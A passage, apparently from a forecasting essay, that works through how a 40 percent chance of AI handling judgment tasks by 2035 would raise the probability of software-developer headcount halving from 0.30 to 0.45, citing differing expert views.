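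Faster AI progress can still change the headcount forecast a great deal, but it does so mainly through the last step. The elasticity calculation assumes that extra demand for engineering creates work for engineers. If AI could do the judgment tasks too, that demand would create work for more agents. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that large firms have such AI in use by 2035, and that headcount then halves with a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.35. The last step becomes

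0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.53,

and the chance that headcount halves by 2035 rises from 0.30 to 0.45. A professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Software Developers* doubts that even this would settle the matter, writing that AI could be "awesome at software development" within two years without completely replacing developers. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's dates would put the 40 percent much higher, and someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that better models alone won't automate deciding and delivering would put it near zero.
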